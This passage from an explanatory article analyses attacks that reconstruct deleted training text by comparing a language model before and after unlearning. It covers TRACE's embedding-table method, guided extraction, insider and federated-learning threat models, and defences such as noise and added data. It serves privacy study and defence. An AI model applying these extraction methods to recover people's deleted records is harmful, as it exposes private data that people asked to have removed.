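The increase may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because the baseline is a single greedy continuation from the old model. If the attacker samples from the old model instead, token A has a one in five chance of appearing. Repeated sampling might recover some of the same passages without the new model, although the attacker would have to choose among more candidates.

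Another test would be to replace the retrained model with the original Llama 2, from before any fine-tuning. Anyone can download Llama 2, and it wasn't trained on the news articles either, because they date from after its release. If the attack worked nearly as well with that substitute, the attacker would gain little from the deletion. Wu and colleagues don't report this comparison, but the retrained model is probably a better reference because it differs from the old model mainly in the missing text.

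The experiments also differ from retraining a large model from scratch. Both models started from the same pretrained weights and were trained in the same way on a small dataset, the second without a tenth of the data. Two full training runs would start from different random weights, and one person's records would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens. The two models would differ for many reasons unrelated to the deletion, which could hide its effect. The attack worked about equally well for forget sets of different sizes, which is some evidence that it would work on small deletions, but nobody has shown that it works after full retraining. The results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a public model on its own records and later has to delete some of them.

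### Attackers who don't know the opening

*TRACE* compares the old model with the new one and doesn't require the attacker to know how any deleted text begins. It starts with the models' embedding tables, which hold a row of numbers for each token. In most of the models tested, approximate unlearning changed only the rows for tokens involved in the unlearning, so the attacker could list those tokens by comparing the two tables. The attack then builds sentences from these tokens, favouring those that the old model predicts well and the new one predicts badly.

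Exact unlearning resisted this attack much better. On news sentences, with the small model TinyLlama, the attacker exactly reconstructed 51.25 percent of the deleted texts after NPO but only 5 percent after retraining. An attacker who could see token probabilities but not weights still reconstructed 27.5 percent after NPO.

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker extracted more text after exact unlearning than after approximate unlearning. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, the extraction rate using both models was 12.0 percent after exact unlearning and between 7.3 and 9.0 percent after six approximate methods, compared with 7.0 percent using the old model alone. Most of the approximate methods had badly damaged the new model, so the difference between the old and new models reflected that damage as well as the missing text.

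These results can both be right because the attacks depend on different conditions. Wu and colleagues' attack needs a new model that accurately predicts what someone would write without knowledge of the deleted text, and retraining provides one. *TRACE* has to find the deleted text first, which is easier when unlearning has specifically lowered that text's probability. Approximate unlearning isn't safer overall, though. When both attacks were given the same opening words of texts that gradient ascent had removed, *TRACE* recovered more.

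### Published weights and saved probabilities

A developer can't recall an open-weight model. Publishing a retrained version protects the deleted data from anyone who downloads only that version, but it lets everyone who kept the old one compare the two. Frequent releases that each remove a few records would make these comparisons more revealing, because each pair of versions would differ by less. The comparison can also expose people who never requested a deletion. According to *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), it makes membership inference easier even on records that the developer kept.

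People inside a company may also have both versions, since companies often keep old models so they can undo a faulty update. *TRACE* mentions engineers and auditors. In federated learning, every participant may receive successive versions of the shared model. If one participant's deletion is the only change between two versions, any of the others could try to reconstruct what that participant removed.

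Saved probabilities are less useful than weights because they cover only the continuations that the attacker requested. Suppose the old model continued with token B, and the attacker saved its probabilities along that path. If the guided attack now selects token A, the attacker needs the old model's probabilities after A but doesn't have them. To cover every combination of the five most likely tokens at each of ten positions, the attacker would have needed to save about 2.4 million sets of probabilities for each text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may not have saved enough.

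This limit disappears if the provider keeps both versions online, as companies often do during an update. The attacker can then query both models at every step. A provider that returns probabilities should therefore withdraw the old version before releasing the new one, or stop returning probabilities.

An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens gives limited protection. If a token had a probability of 0.20 in the old model and is missing from the new model's list, its new probability is at most 1/21, so the attacker can tell that the token has become much less likely without seeing the exact figure. With w = 2, its score is at least 0.20² × 21, or 0.84.

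### Defences that change the new model

Using Phi-1.5 and the news articles, Wu and colleagues tested two ways of hiding the effect of a deletion. The first was to add unrelated text, on subjects such as law and physics, when they retrained the model. Even adding ten times as much text as they had deleted, which more than doubled the cost of training, reduced extraction only slightly. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that in earlier work on successive versions of language models, adding or removing other data similarly didn't prevent leaks. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a deletion to go unnoticed just because it is part of a larger update.

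They also added random noise to each training step. With enough noise, having both models gave the attacker little more than having the old model alone, but the new model then did barely better on the retained articles than a model that had never trained on them. The three defences that Hu and colleagues tried against their own attack also made the unlearned model less useful.

Even a perfect defence of this kind would only bring the attacker back to the 10.1 percent reached here with the old model alone, because changing the new model cannot remove text from a copy that somebody has already saved.
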